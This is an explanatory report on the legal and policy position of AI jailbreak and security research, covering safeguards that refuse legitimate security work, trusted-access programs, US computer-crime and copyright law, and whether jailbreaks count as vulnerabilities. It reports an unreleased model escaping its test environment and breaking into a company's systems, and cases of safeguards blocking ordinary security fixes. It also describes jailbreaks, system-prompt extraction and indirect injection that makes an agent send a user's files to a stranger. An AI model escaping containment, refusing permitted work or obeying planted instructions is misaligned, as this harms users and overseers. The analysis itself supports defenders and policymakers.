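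Usage terms and account bans have not stopped outside research altogether. Researchers have published jailbreaks of hosted models since at least 2023, and Pliny does so within days of a launch. But the terms may favor people for whom losing an account matters less. How much they do so depends on how often developers enforce them, and there is little public evidence on that.

### When safeguards refuse legitimate security work

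More recently, people who use models to secure software have complained that the safeguards themselves hinder their work, even when no one has been banned.

Anthropic largely agrees about the facts. It writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", because the same skill can be used to find a flaw to repair or to attack. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort security requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. An honest engineer and a criminal can send the same words, so in the middle categories the classifiers will inevitably block some legitimate requests and allow some malicious ones.

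One such mistake appears in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own project. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic tells customers that they can review code and patch known issues without special access, so by its own account this shouldn't happen.

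Refusals do more harm during an attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, delayed the response. Most companies would have found the switch harder, because working with such models is Hugging Face's business.

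Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, advises organizations to track how often their models refuse requests, but it gives no refusal rate itself. The anecdotes show that legitimate work gets blocked, but they don't show how often.

Refusals that slow researchers also slow attackers, which is the argument for accepting them. How much they slow attackers depends on what else attackers can use. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model in the same family that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The test comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but it weakens Anthropic's argument for strict safeguards as much as it supports it, because a criminal whom Claude refuses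 can use another model.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) concludes that developers should make cyber abilities widely available, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on models that developers monitor. Trim, a forum user who sold a scanning tool built on jailbroken Claude, is a single counterexample.

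Saxe's plan would spare engineers a lot of refusals. It would probably also make account bans more important, because a developer that lets more requests through has to catch abusers afterward. Independent researchers could then test more freely, but mistaken suspensions would be a greater risk, so they would need a fast appeal even more than they do now.

### Trusted-access programs

Developers have mostly responded by loosening safeguards for people they have vetted. Anthropic's program has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with test results from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw.

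| Access | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Test tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyday secure programming | — | — | 50 |
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days | 46 |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer | 0 |
| Specialized | Testing critical infrastructure | Organizations | None | No figure given |

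Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 34 of the 50 tasks with Red Team access, the same number as with no safeguards. The result shows that the Red Team tier allows much more than the Defense tier. The tasks were presumably offensive, so it was appropriate for the Defense tier to block many of them, and the result doesn't measure how often that tier blocks a defender's ordinary work.

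Individuals can apply only for Defense access. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Techtipsy objected to the ID check, the wait of several business days and the loss of exemptions from data retention. The last objection is only partly right under the current rules, because an organization that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. An individual without one has to let Anthropic retain the data, which is a serious drawback for someone studying an unpatched flaw, since anyone who obtained the prompts could exploit the flaw.

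A lone researcher who wants to write exploits could register a firm. The firm could apply for Red Team access if a recent CVE entry credited it by name. Without that or a similar credential, it must be at least a year old, employ two testers with offensive security certificates and supply evidence of recent work. It must also attest to background checks and other controls. These requirements are sensible for a company, but they exclude many of the hobbyists and students who find flaws.

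A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion", a kind of clause that safe-harbor advocates object to.

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is similar. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, says approved users can look for flaws, analyze malware and check patches. Writing exploits, even under controlled conditions, requires a higher level of access, and some filters remain for everyone. Google's Fairwind Program gives selected defenders early access to its security models. In September it had more than 650 partners drawn from government agencies, Google Cloud customers and security companies, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards,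 and Access Programs* (2026).

These programs do much more for people who use a model to test other software than for people who want to test the model itself. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to everyone it approves, so a researcher with Defense access may ask Claude to reverse-engineer malware but needs separate authorization before trying to jailbreak Claude.

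## Whether computer-crime and copyright law threatens AI researchers

A lawsuit or a criminal charge could harm a researcher much more than losing her account. Safe-harbor advocates worry most about two federal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1984 and forbids hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), from 1998, forbids breaking the digital locks around copyrighted works. A developer could also sue under contract law over a breach of its terms of use. If a researcher types prompts into her own account, section 1201 probably doesn't apply, the CFAA might, and she has very likely broken the contract.

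### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Federal prosecutors can bring charges under the CFAA, and companies can sue, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000. The Act has no exemption for research. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), one of the few detailed analyses of how the Act applies to prompts, concentrates on two of its provisions.

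The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Someone who breaks into a system she has no right to use acts without authorization. The second phrase applies to people who may use a system but go beyond what they are allowed to do, and courts disagreed for years about where that limit was. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) recounts that many courts counted anything the computer's owner had forbidden. Companies could therefore use a hacking statute against people who had only broken a website's terms of service. On that reading, any jailbreak that violated a usage policy could have been a federal crime.

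The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database after someone offered to pay him for it. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person exceeds her access only when she obtains information from areas of a system that are off limits to her, "such as files, folders, or databases". If she may enter an area, her reasons for entering don't matter under the Act.

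The second provision forbids intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command", and it applies even to people with valid accounts. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Two related offenses cover people with no authorization at all who cause damage recklessly, or who cause damage and loss unintentionally.

### The Justice Department's promise

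On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. Finding flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. According to Legal News (2022), prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section advises against it, they must tell the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get the Deputy's approval.

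The definition fits someone looking for a way to steal data from a chatbot, but it fits a researcher who measures dangerous dieting advice much less well, because bad advice isn't obviously a security flaw. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI. In late 2024, the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. When HackerOne launched its AI safe harbor, it still had no further guidance from the department, CyberScoop reported.

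A less noticed part of the policy may still help the dieting researcher. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department will also decline cases based solely on exceeding contractual authorization. If she only broke a usage policy from her own account, prosecutors should decline to charge her whether or not her work counts as security research. The policy therefore still leaves a gap for AI safety testing, but a smaller one than it first appears.

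Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil claims, so companies can still sue, and the Act itself contains no good-faith defense. The federal policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. The department can also withdraw the policy, which Albert and colleagues warn "could change tomorrow".

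### Whether a prompt can break the Act

Albert and colleagues use "prompt injection" for any input that makes a model act against its designer's wishes, including jailbreaks. In their view, the attacker's legal risk depends on whether the attacker already had access to the model and whether the attack only obtained information or also did harm.

The law is clearest when a researcher has no permission to use the system. Someone who gets past a login to reach a company's internal model, then prompts it for secrets, has accessed it without authorization. Her good intentions would not protect her unless the company had agreed to the test.

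Most jailbreakers have accounts, so their liability depends on whether a language model has separate "areas". Typically, a filter checks the user's words, the application adds its hidden system prompt, the model writes a reply, and a second filter checks the reply. A court could treat all this as one system that the user may enter, or it could decide that the model or the system prompt is a separate area with its own access restriction.

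Albert and colleagues find support for both views in *Van Buren*. Some passages describe exceeding access as entering a forbidden area. On that reading, a jailbreaker who tricks a model into revealing information may be doing something wrong, but she doesn't exceed her access, because she never enters anything beyond the text box. Under other passages, it matters only whether she obtained information from an area that was off limits, and a court might even find that a safety filter put the information off limits. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

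They add that the risk of liability grows if a model is just a powerful kind of database. This is hard to follow, because if there is only one database and the user may query it, she would seem to have no further access barrier to bypass.

Other legal scholars are similarly divided. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that some prompt injection may violate federal law. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes the narrower view that, after *Van Buren*, misusing a site you may lawfully enter does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question".

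For an ordinary jailbreak, the narrower view seems stronger. A model that explains how to make a weapon composes the answer, so it is hard to argue that the user took it from a forbidden folder. A hidden system prompt or a confidential training document is closer to a stored file, and most of Albert and colleagues' harder examples involve material of this kind.

The damage provision is less of a threat to jailbreakers, because courts have generally held that exposing confidential information is not damage, though slowing a system down can be. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a federal appeals court found damage where a union's campaign of calls and emails had interfered with a company's ability to use its own systems. A researcher who sends 1,000 prompts over a week will not do that to a large chatbot. An attack that stops the service for other users, or corrupts the output they receive, is much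 more likely to count as damage.

Indirect prompt injection complicates the question of intent, because an innocent user triggers the attack by asking an agent to read a web page. Albert and colleagues think this makes liability less likely.

They also consider a free-speech defense. Most prompts are plain English, and a law that punished someone for typing "ignore your instructions" might not survive a First Amendment challenge. But a court could decide that a prompt works like computer code and deserves less protection.

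An agent under test may also break into somebody else's computer. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advises companies that test agents with reduced safety controls to record their risk assessment, containment measures and who approved the test. Such a record can help rebut a claim of recklessness, so an outside researcher would be wise to keep one too.

### Whether a safeguard is a digital lock

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. To circumvent is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must normally require some information or process, such as a password or a decryption key, before it gives access to the work. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Prosecutors can bring charges only if the violation was willful and for commercial gain.

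Copyright law is connected to jailbreaks because a chatbot runs on software, some of which is probably copyrighted, and getting past a safeguard is commonly called a "bypass".

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already has an exemption. In the review that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers study bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that his proposal also covered sharing the methods and results.

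Others asked for more. They included HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics that included several authors of the 2024 safe-harbor paper. They wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research on all sorts of harmful output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out their case:

- Account requirements, limits on how fast a user may send requests, and guardrails all stand between researchers and models. Getting past any of them might count as circumvention.
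- The existing exemption covers security, so it may not protect someone who studies discrimination or sexual imagery.
- The research copies little or nothing from the software, and any copying is fair use.
- Fear of liability under section 1201 adds to the fear of losing an account. In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the number of people who had signed the safe-harbor open letter showed how widespread this worry was.

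The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Office about the value of such research.

The opponents were mostly trade groups. ACT, an association of app makers, said the proposal was so broad that it could damage all software markets. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover disc players with AI features. The best objection came from a coalition of copyright owners, which said the petitioners had not identified a lock or explained how they would break it. The coalition thought the real obstacle was the developers' terms of use, and that Congress, rather than a copyright review, should make new law for AI.

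### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Register narrowed the proposal to research on AI services that companies run on their own servers, because the petitioners' evidence concerned those services. She agreed that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. She still recommended refusing the proposal because she found that section 1201 was not causing the researchers' difficulties.

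Her first reason was that a company running its own service can ban anyone it likes, and an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't change that. She quoted the safe-harbor paper's own warning that legal protection alone does not prevent account suspensions.

Her other reason was that the methods the researchers described probably aren't circumvention at all. She took them one at a time:

- **Accounts.** A login is a genuine lock, and hacking one could violate section 1201. But researchers described opening new accounts or using valid ones in forbidden ways. Most federal trial courts to consider the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
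- **Rate limits.** These don't ask the user for anything before letting her in. They only ask her to slow down. A program that waits longer after each error is following the rule. Switching internet addresses to avoid a limit also appeared to fall outside the law, although she had little evidence on that.
- **Guardrails.** Almost any prompt gets through, so guardrails don't control access in the way that a password does. The system also handles a jailbreak like any other prompt. The user has avoided the purpose of the safeguard without disabling it.
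- **Retraining.** Researchers can weaken a model's safety training by training it further on their own data. The Register doubted that safety training was a lock, partly because harmless retraining can weaken it by accident.

The petitioners' evidence was also weak. They cited Gelei Deng and colleagues, who had limited their tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended. This is one of the few documented cases of suspensions restricting jailbreak research, but the Register found nothing to suggest that section 1201 had discouraged the team. In the same study, the team also tested jailbreaks on OpenAI, Microsoft and Google chatbots without any reported trouble.

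She wanted some objective reason to fear a lawsuit, though she did not require proof of one or even a threatening letter. General statements about chilling effects weren't enough. She also worried that an exemption could imply that any research outside its terms was illegal.

The Librarian adopted her advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

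The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, disagreed and supported an exemption. It accepted the Register's conclusions about new accounts and rate limits, but argued that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt is circumvention because the developer trained the model not to reveal it. If NTIA is right, a jailbreaker like Pliny, who published what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, faces more risk under section 1201 than someone who gets a chatbot to write malware.

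### Why the losing side called it a partial win

HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* found some good news in the refusal, as did Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra in their post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Geiger had argued for the exemption at the hearings, so he had a reason to present the result favorably, but he has a good point. An exemption would have lasted three years and come with conditions. The Copyright Office instead explained why section 1201 probably doesn't cover the researchers' usual methods. Researchers threatened under section 1201 for using these methods can now quote that explanation in their reply.

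The Register's analysis still doesn't give researchers a safe harbor. She wrote that liability was "unlikely" on the evidence she had, and a court could disagree. Her analysis also doesn't cover models built into devices. A researcher who breaks encryption on a household robot to study whether it discriminates may still violate section 1201, because the research isn't for security.

The next review is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents' and 22 March for replies. The Office has sorted the requests into ten classes but does not say in its overview whether AI research is among them. Anyone who wants an AI exemption will need evidence that the last petition lacked, such as a project that somebody dropped specifically because of section 1201.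 The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition, so the security research exemption should continue until 2030.

### Contracts and trade secrets

At the 2024 hearings, the copyright owners' lawyer correctly told the researchers that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". A user who accepts a policy against jailbreaking and then jailbreaks the model has probably broken a contract, whether or not jailbreaking violates federal hacking law.

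Only the developer can enforce that contract, and a breach isn't a crime. The developer would normally have to prove its losses from the breach, which could be very small. A researcher who sends 1,000 prompts through a paid API has already paid for the computing, and it would be hard for the developer to recover damages for embarrassment after she publishes. The developer might ask a judge to order her to stop, but closing her account is quicker and cheaper. The main danger to her is the expense of defending a lawsuit, which a large company can impose even with a weak case.

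Extracting confidential material is riskier. Developers hide system prompts partly to protect them from competitors, and *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, warns that prompt injection raises new questions about trade secrets. A researcher who reports obtaining a system prompt but doesn't publish it gives the developer fewer grounds for complaint.

### One researcher, three legal positions

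The dieting researcher can show how these laws fit together.

A researcher who types a jailbreak prompt into her own account is using a system she is allowed to access. She damages nothing and obtains only text that the model generated for her. A CFAA claim would depend on the broader reading of *Van Buren*, and under federal policy prosecutors should not charge someone merely for breaking a contract. The Copyright Office thinks section 1201 doesn't apply. The remaining risk is a claim for breach of contract, because she has probably broken the provider's terms.

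If a developer bans a researcher and she opens a new account, Section 1201 still seems not to apply, since even NTIA agreed on this point. The CFAA becomes more of a worry, because telling a particular person to stay out may revoke her authorization even if a website's general rules would not. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter ordering it to stop. An automatic suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and the decision came before *Van Buren*, so the outcome for the researcher is uncertain.

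Borrowing a colleague's login wouldn't be safer. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* quotes advice that a researcher does not violate the CFAA if she has valid credentials "issued to you", but a colleague's login was issued to someone else. If she signs up under a false name, she may also need to consider fraud law.

Finally, she finds a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's conversations. She was never allowed to read those stored records, so this is the easiest of her three acts to describe as obtaining information from a forbidden area. She could still argue that she never entered that area. If a court disagreed, the developer could try to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the leak. At $125 an hour, one engineer's work would reach the $5,000 threshold in a 40-hour week.

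This is also the case that the Justice Department's policy on security research fits best, because a leak between customers is clearly a security flaw. The researcher could avoid real customers' data by getting the developer's permission to use two test accounts, putting invented conversations in one and trying to extract them from the other.

### Lawsuits and charges so far

No developer seems to have sued an independent researcher for jailbreaking a model, and no prosecutor seems to have charged one. The strongest evidence covers only section 1201 and ends in October 2024, when the Copyright Office found no example of anyone threatening an AI researcher under that law. In the best test case, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who opened two more accounts to finish his project and lost those as well. The Office found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201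 claim, and it considered the new warning in Midjourney's terms too vague to count as a threat.

OpenAI came closer to treating prompts as hacking in February 2024. It asked a court to dismiss claims in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against it and said that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not sue the *Times* for hacking, but a researcher who read the filing would have reason to wonder how the company might describe her work.

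An older case from security research gives more grounds for concern. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority sued three MIT students who planned to explain at the DEF CON conference how to ride the Boston subway for free. It argued that the talk would violate the CFAA by sending information that could damage a computer. A temporary court order kept the students from speaking. After the conference, a judge said the authority's reading of the law was probably wrong, and the parties settled.

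Albert and colleagues also point to archives of decades of companies' legal threats against security researchers. Many such threats never reach a court, so we can't tell from a lack of lawsuits against AI researchers how many have given up after being threatened.

### What the new state laws leave out

In August, Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten AI bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offense for researchers or gives them a safe harbor.

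Disclose.io expects the bills to affect security testers indirectly, by giving developers one more reason to refuse a tester's request when they aren't sure about it. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing a criminal from a tester whom the system's owner has hired. The bill's definition covers only harm involving more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorized test comes close. But developers have to judge which requests are dangerous before any harm occurs, so they will restrict any ability that might lead to harm on that scale.

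Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Measuring the effect of the laws alone would be difficult.

California's law and several others use a narrower description, which covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This leaves out a person who directs each step of a test, but perhaps not a tester whose agent works alone overnight. Connecticut's wording is the best for researchers because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner granted, so a test with the owner's permission isn't one. That helps people who use AI to test their clients' systems, but not people who jailbreak the AI itself without the developer's permission.

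### Britain and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. Like the CFAA, it was written without a defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards.

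Portugal changed its law that same month with Decree-Law 125/2025, which exempts some unauthorized security research from punishment. The researcher's only aims must be to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them, and she may not profit beyond her normal pay. She must do no more than is necessary, report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, and delete any data within ten days of the fix. Unlike the Justice Department's policy, this is a statute, so a prosecutor can't withdraw it.

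The law still doesn't fit jailbreaks well. It excludes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or secrets. A jailbreak does something similar to a machine, and a court would have to decide whether that counts. The researcher would also have to show that a chatbot's bad answer is a vulnerability.

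## Whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability

Portugal's exemption and the US Justice Department's charging policy both protect people who look for security vulnerabilities, so a jailbreaker can fully rely on them only if a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability. The classification also affects which company team responds to her report, whether a bounty applies, and whether the flaw gets a CVE identifier.

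### Two reports to one company

Suppose two researchers write to OpenAI. Ana has found a way to read another customer's files through ChatGPT, and Beth has found a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons.

Ana's report belongs in the security bounty, which covers flaws that give users access to data or functions beyond their permissions. A prosecutor would struggle to deny that she was testing for a security flaw. Unlike Ana's, Beth's finding could help somebody kill a large number of people, but OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it opened in March 2026. She can apply to a private campaign on biological risks when the company next runs one. She won't get a CVE number either, because OpenAI's policy on assigning them leaves out jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025).

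Many other companies draw a similar line. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. More than a third had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Of the policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them and eight did not. For prompt injection, ten accepted reports and four did not. The difference is large, though it is based on a small number of policies.

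Safe-harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. But a vulnerability policy's safe harbor may not help someone if the policy excludes their finding.

### The case for the label

Developers rely on safeguards when they decide that a model is fit to release, and a jailbreak defeats those safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article by a security specialist, calls jailbreaks the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability.

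The definition of a vulnerability in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) could support this view. It covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also behavior that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A developer's rule against helping with nerve agents is explicit, but people disagree about whether it is a security policy or a content policy.

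Some jailbreaks also work reliably enough to test. Timm and colleagues called a technique universal only if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. Some ordinary software bugs occur less reliably than that, because they appear only when two processes happen to run in a particular order.

Developers can often block a particular jailbreak, too. After the report that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to a Resilient Cyber article. The article compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Nobody has eliminated SQL injection, but security teams still record and fix each case.

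That comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can completely fix a SQL injection vulnerability by keeping the user's text separate from the commands, while a jailbreaker can reword a prompt that stops working.

Piao and colleagues describe another argument, based on outcomes. If a command leaks private data, it doesn't matter whether it went through a database or a language model. This is a good reason to treat some attacks on models as ordinary vulnerabilities, but a weaker reason to treat jailbreaks that way than it seems. A user who gets weapons advice in her own chat has not read anyone's data, altered any records or slowed the service. Her jailbreak is a vulnerability under this argument only if harm to people outside the system counts as an outcome.

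### The case against the label

Google's rules, as Piao and colleagues quote them, exclude jailbreaks because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and because a complete fix "may be completely infeasible". A jailbroken model also composes its weapons advice rather than retrieving it from a restricted file, and it uses some of the same knowledge it needs to help a chemistry student.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions to ask before giving a model a CVE:

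1. Did the model fail at turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no. It argues that a jailbroken model is still applying its parameters as trained, and that every model is open to the same kinds of attack. The possible exception is a model that somebody deliberately poisoned during training, because users can trace and avoid the tampered file.

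But NVIDIA does blame the application around the model for not detecting or limiting hostile requests. The company behind a chatbot often builds both the model and the application, and in that case the flaw is still in its product.

The answer to the second question is also less obvious than NVIDIA suggests. Timm and colleagues easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. All three models are open to attack in principle, but a customer choosing between them would want to know that Grok 4.5 was easier to jailbreak.

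Jailbreak reports are hard to judge because a technique may work only some of the time. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) note that flaws in machine-learning models, unlike ordinary software flaws, have to meet a threshold of statistical validity. According to Piao and colleagues, Meta excludes results that "cannot consistently be reproduced". This reasonably saves staff from chasing a reply that appeared once, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can repeat an unreliable technique until it works.

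A proof now supports the objection about complete repair. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't establish how much work an attacker must do to find a gap, which Timm and colleagues found varies enormously between models. Safeguards can therefore still be compared by how hard they are to break.

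Finally, many jailbreaks achieve very little. Piao and colleagues collected companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, the most common reason, and seven said that the supposed attack was expected behavior. If getting a model to swear counted as a vulnerability, security teams would soon receive too many worthless reports, as curl has.

### Two ways to divide jailbreaks

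One compromise is to count only some jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2024) takes roughly this position when it ties a jailbreak's severity to "the guardrail that it circumvented". In another post, Microsoft cites making a chatbot talk like a pirate as an example of a less harmful result.

This is sensible, but a company still needs a rule for choosing, and the two rules in common use select different jailbreaks.

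One test for a security vulnerability is whether the attack harms another user of the system. Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection can use the same text, but only the second meets this test. A jailbreaker is the user, and she gets an answer that the developer meant to withhold, whereas indirect prompt injection harms a user whose agent follows a stranger's planted text and acts with her permissions.

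A CVE Program working group has leaned toward this rule. Keller, a product manager at a security company, writes in the post *No CVE, no problem?* that the group's early view was that an injection should generally not receive a CVE if it only gets past detection, but can receive one if it exposes personal data.

The other test is whether the attack gives the attacker a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere. Resilient Cyber adds that the answer depends on where the model runs. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot could be a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers.

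### Four test cases

A user who gets a chatbot to insult her has not found a vulnerability under either rule. Anyone who thinks that defeating a control is enough would have to count this as one, because the developer trained the model to be polite.

When a user gets a shopping assistant to recite its system prompt, the hidden instructions it runs on, the attack exposes something the developer wanted to keep confidential, so it looks like an ordinary leak. The leak is serious if the prompt contains a password, though the developer was careless to put one there, but it does little harm if the prompt only tells the assistant to be cheerful.

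If a hidden instruction in a web page makes an agent that is planning a holiday send its user's tax files to a stranger, that is a vulnerability on almost any view, and even NVIDIA could accept a CVE for the application. The weakness in the model is much the same as in a jailbreak, since the model can't reliably tell which text to obey, but here the user's files are stolen.

**A universal jailbreak for weapons questions** defeats an important control and may give the attacker a dangerous ability, if the answers are accurate and hard to find elsewhere. It is the most dangerous of the four cases, but it fits the traditional definition of a vulnerability less well than the recited shopping prompt does, because it doesn't harm another user of the system.

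This suggests that a company shouldn't use the label to decide how urgent a report is. It could keep "security vulnerability" for attacks on users and systems, and still promise a quick reply, a reward and legal protection to someone who reports a serious jailbreak. Beth needs OpenAI to treat her at least as well as Ana, whether or not it calls her finding a vulnerability.

### How three companies draw the line

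The table applies company rules to the four cases. The Google column combines the company's October scope table (Google, 2023) with reports on the program that replaced it. The Microsoft column uses the company's current classification of AI flaws, and the OpenAI column uses its safety bounty.

| Case | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude answer | No reward, but Google wants a report | Content issue, no severity rating | Out of scope |
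| Revealed system prompt | In 2023, in scope only if it held sensitive information | "Not considered to be a vulnerability" | Unclear, though leaks of proprietary information are in scope |
| Hidden instruction that leaks files | In scope | Critical, or Important if the victim has to click | In scope if it works at least half the time |
| Universal jailbreak for weapons questions | No reward, but Google wants a report | Content issue, no severity rating | Out of scope, except in private campaigns |

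Google has changed its bounty program more than its position on whether jailbreaks are security vulnerabilities. In 2023 it added AI flaws to a bounty for abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain the distinction behind that choice. A security vulnerability is a loophole that "requires a fix", whereas an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature that Google would rather protect than switch off.

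In October 2025 Google gave AI flaws their own bug bounty. Its managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new scope still confuses people. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says the program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. But Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* says Google accepts attacks such as an indirect prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door. The two accounts are consistent only if the excluded "prompt injections" are the ones that users type into their own chats. A researcher who found a way to unlock other people's doors might read only SecurityWeek's article and decide not to report it.

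Microsoft published its first severity classification for AI flaws in August 2023 to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss a flaw's impact (Microsoft, 2023). In the current version, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect on security but marks harmful content only as in or out of scope. The content categories include information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm that is "not readily available publicly", so Microsoft applies the rule about dangerous abilities. But a flaw that reveals part of another user's confidential prompt is rated "Important", while a jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent has no rating. Microsoft may well respond faster to the nerve agent jailbreak, but outsiders can't tell that from its classification.

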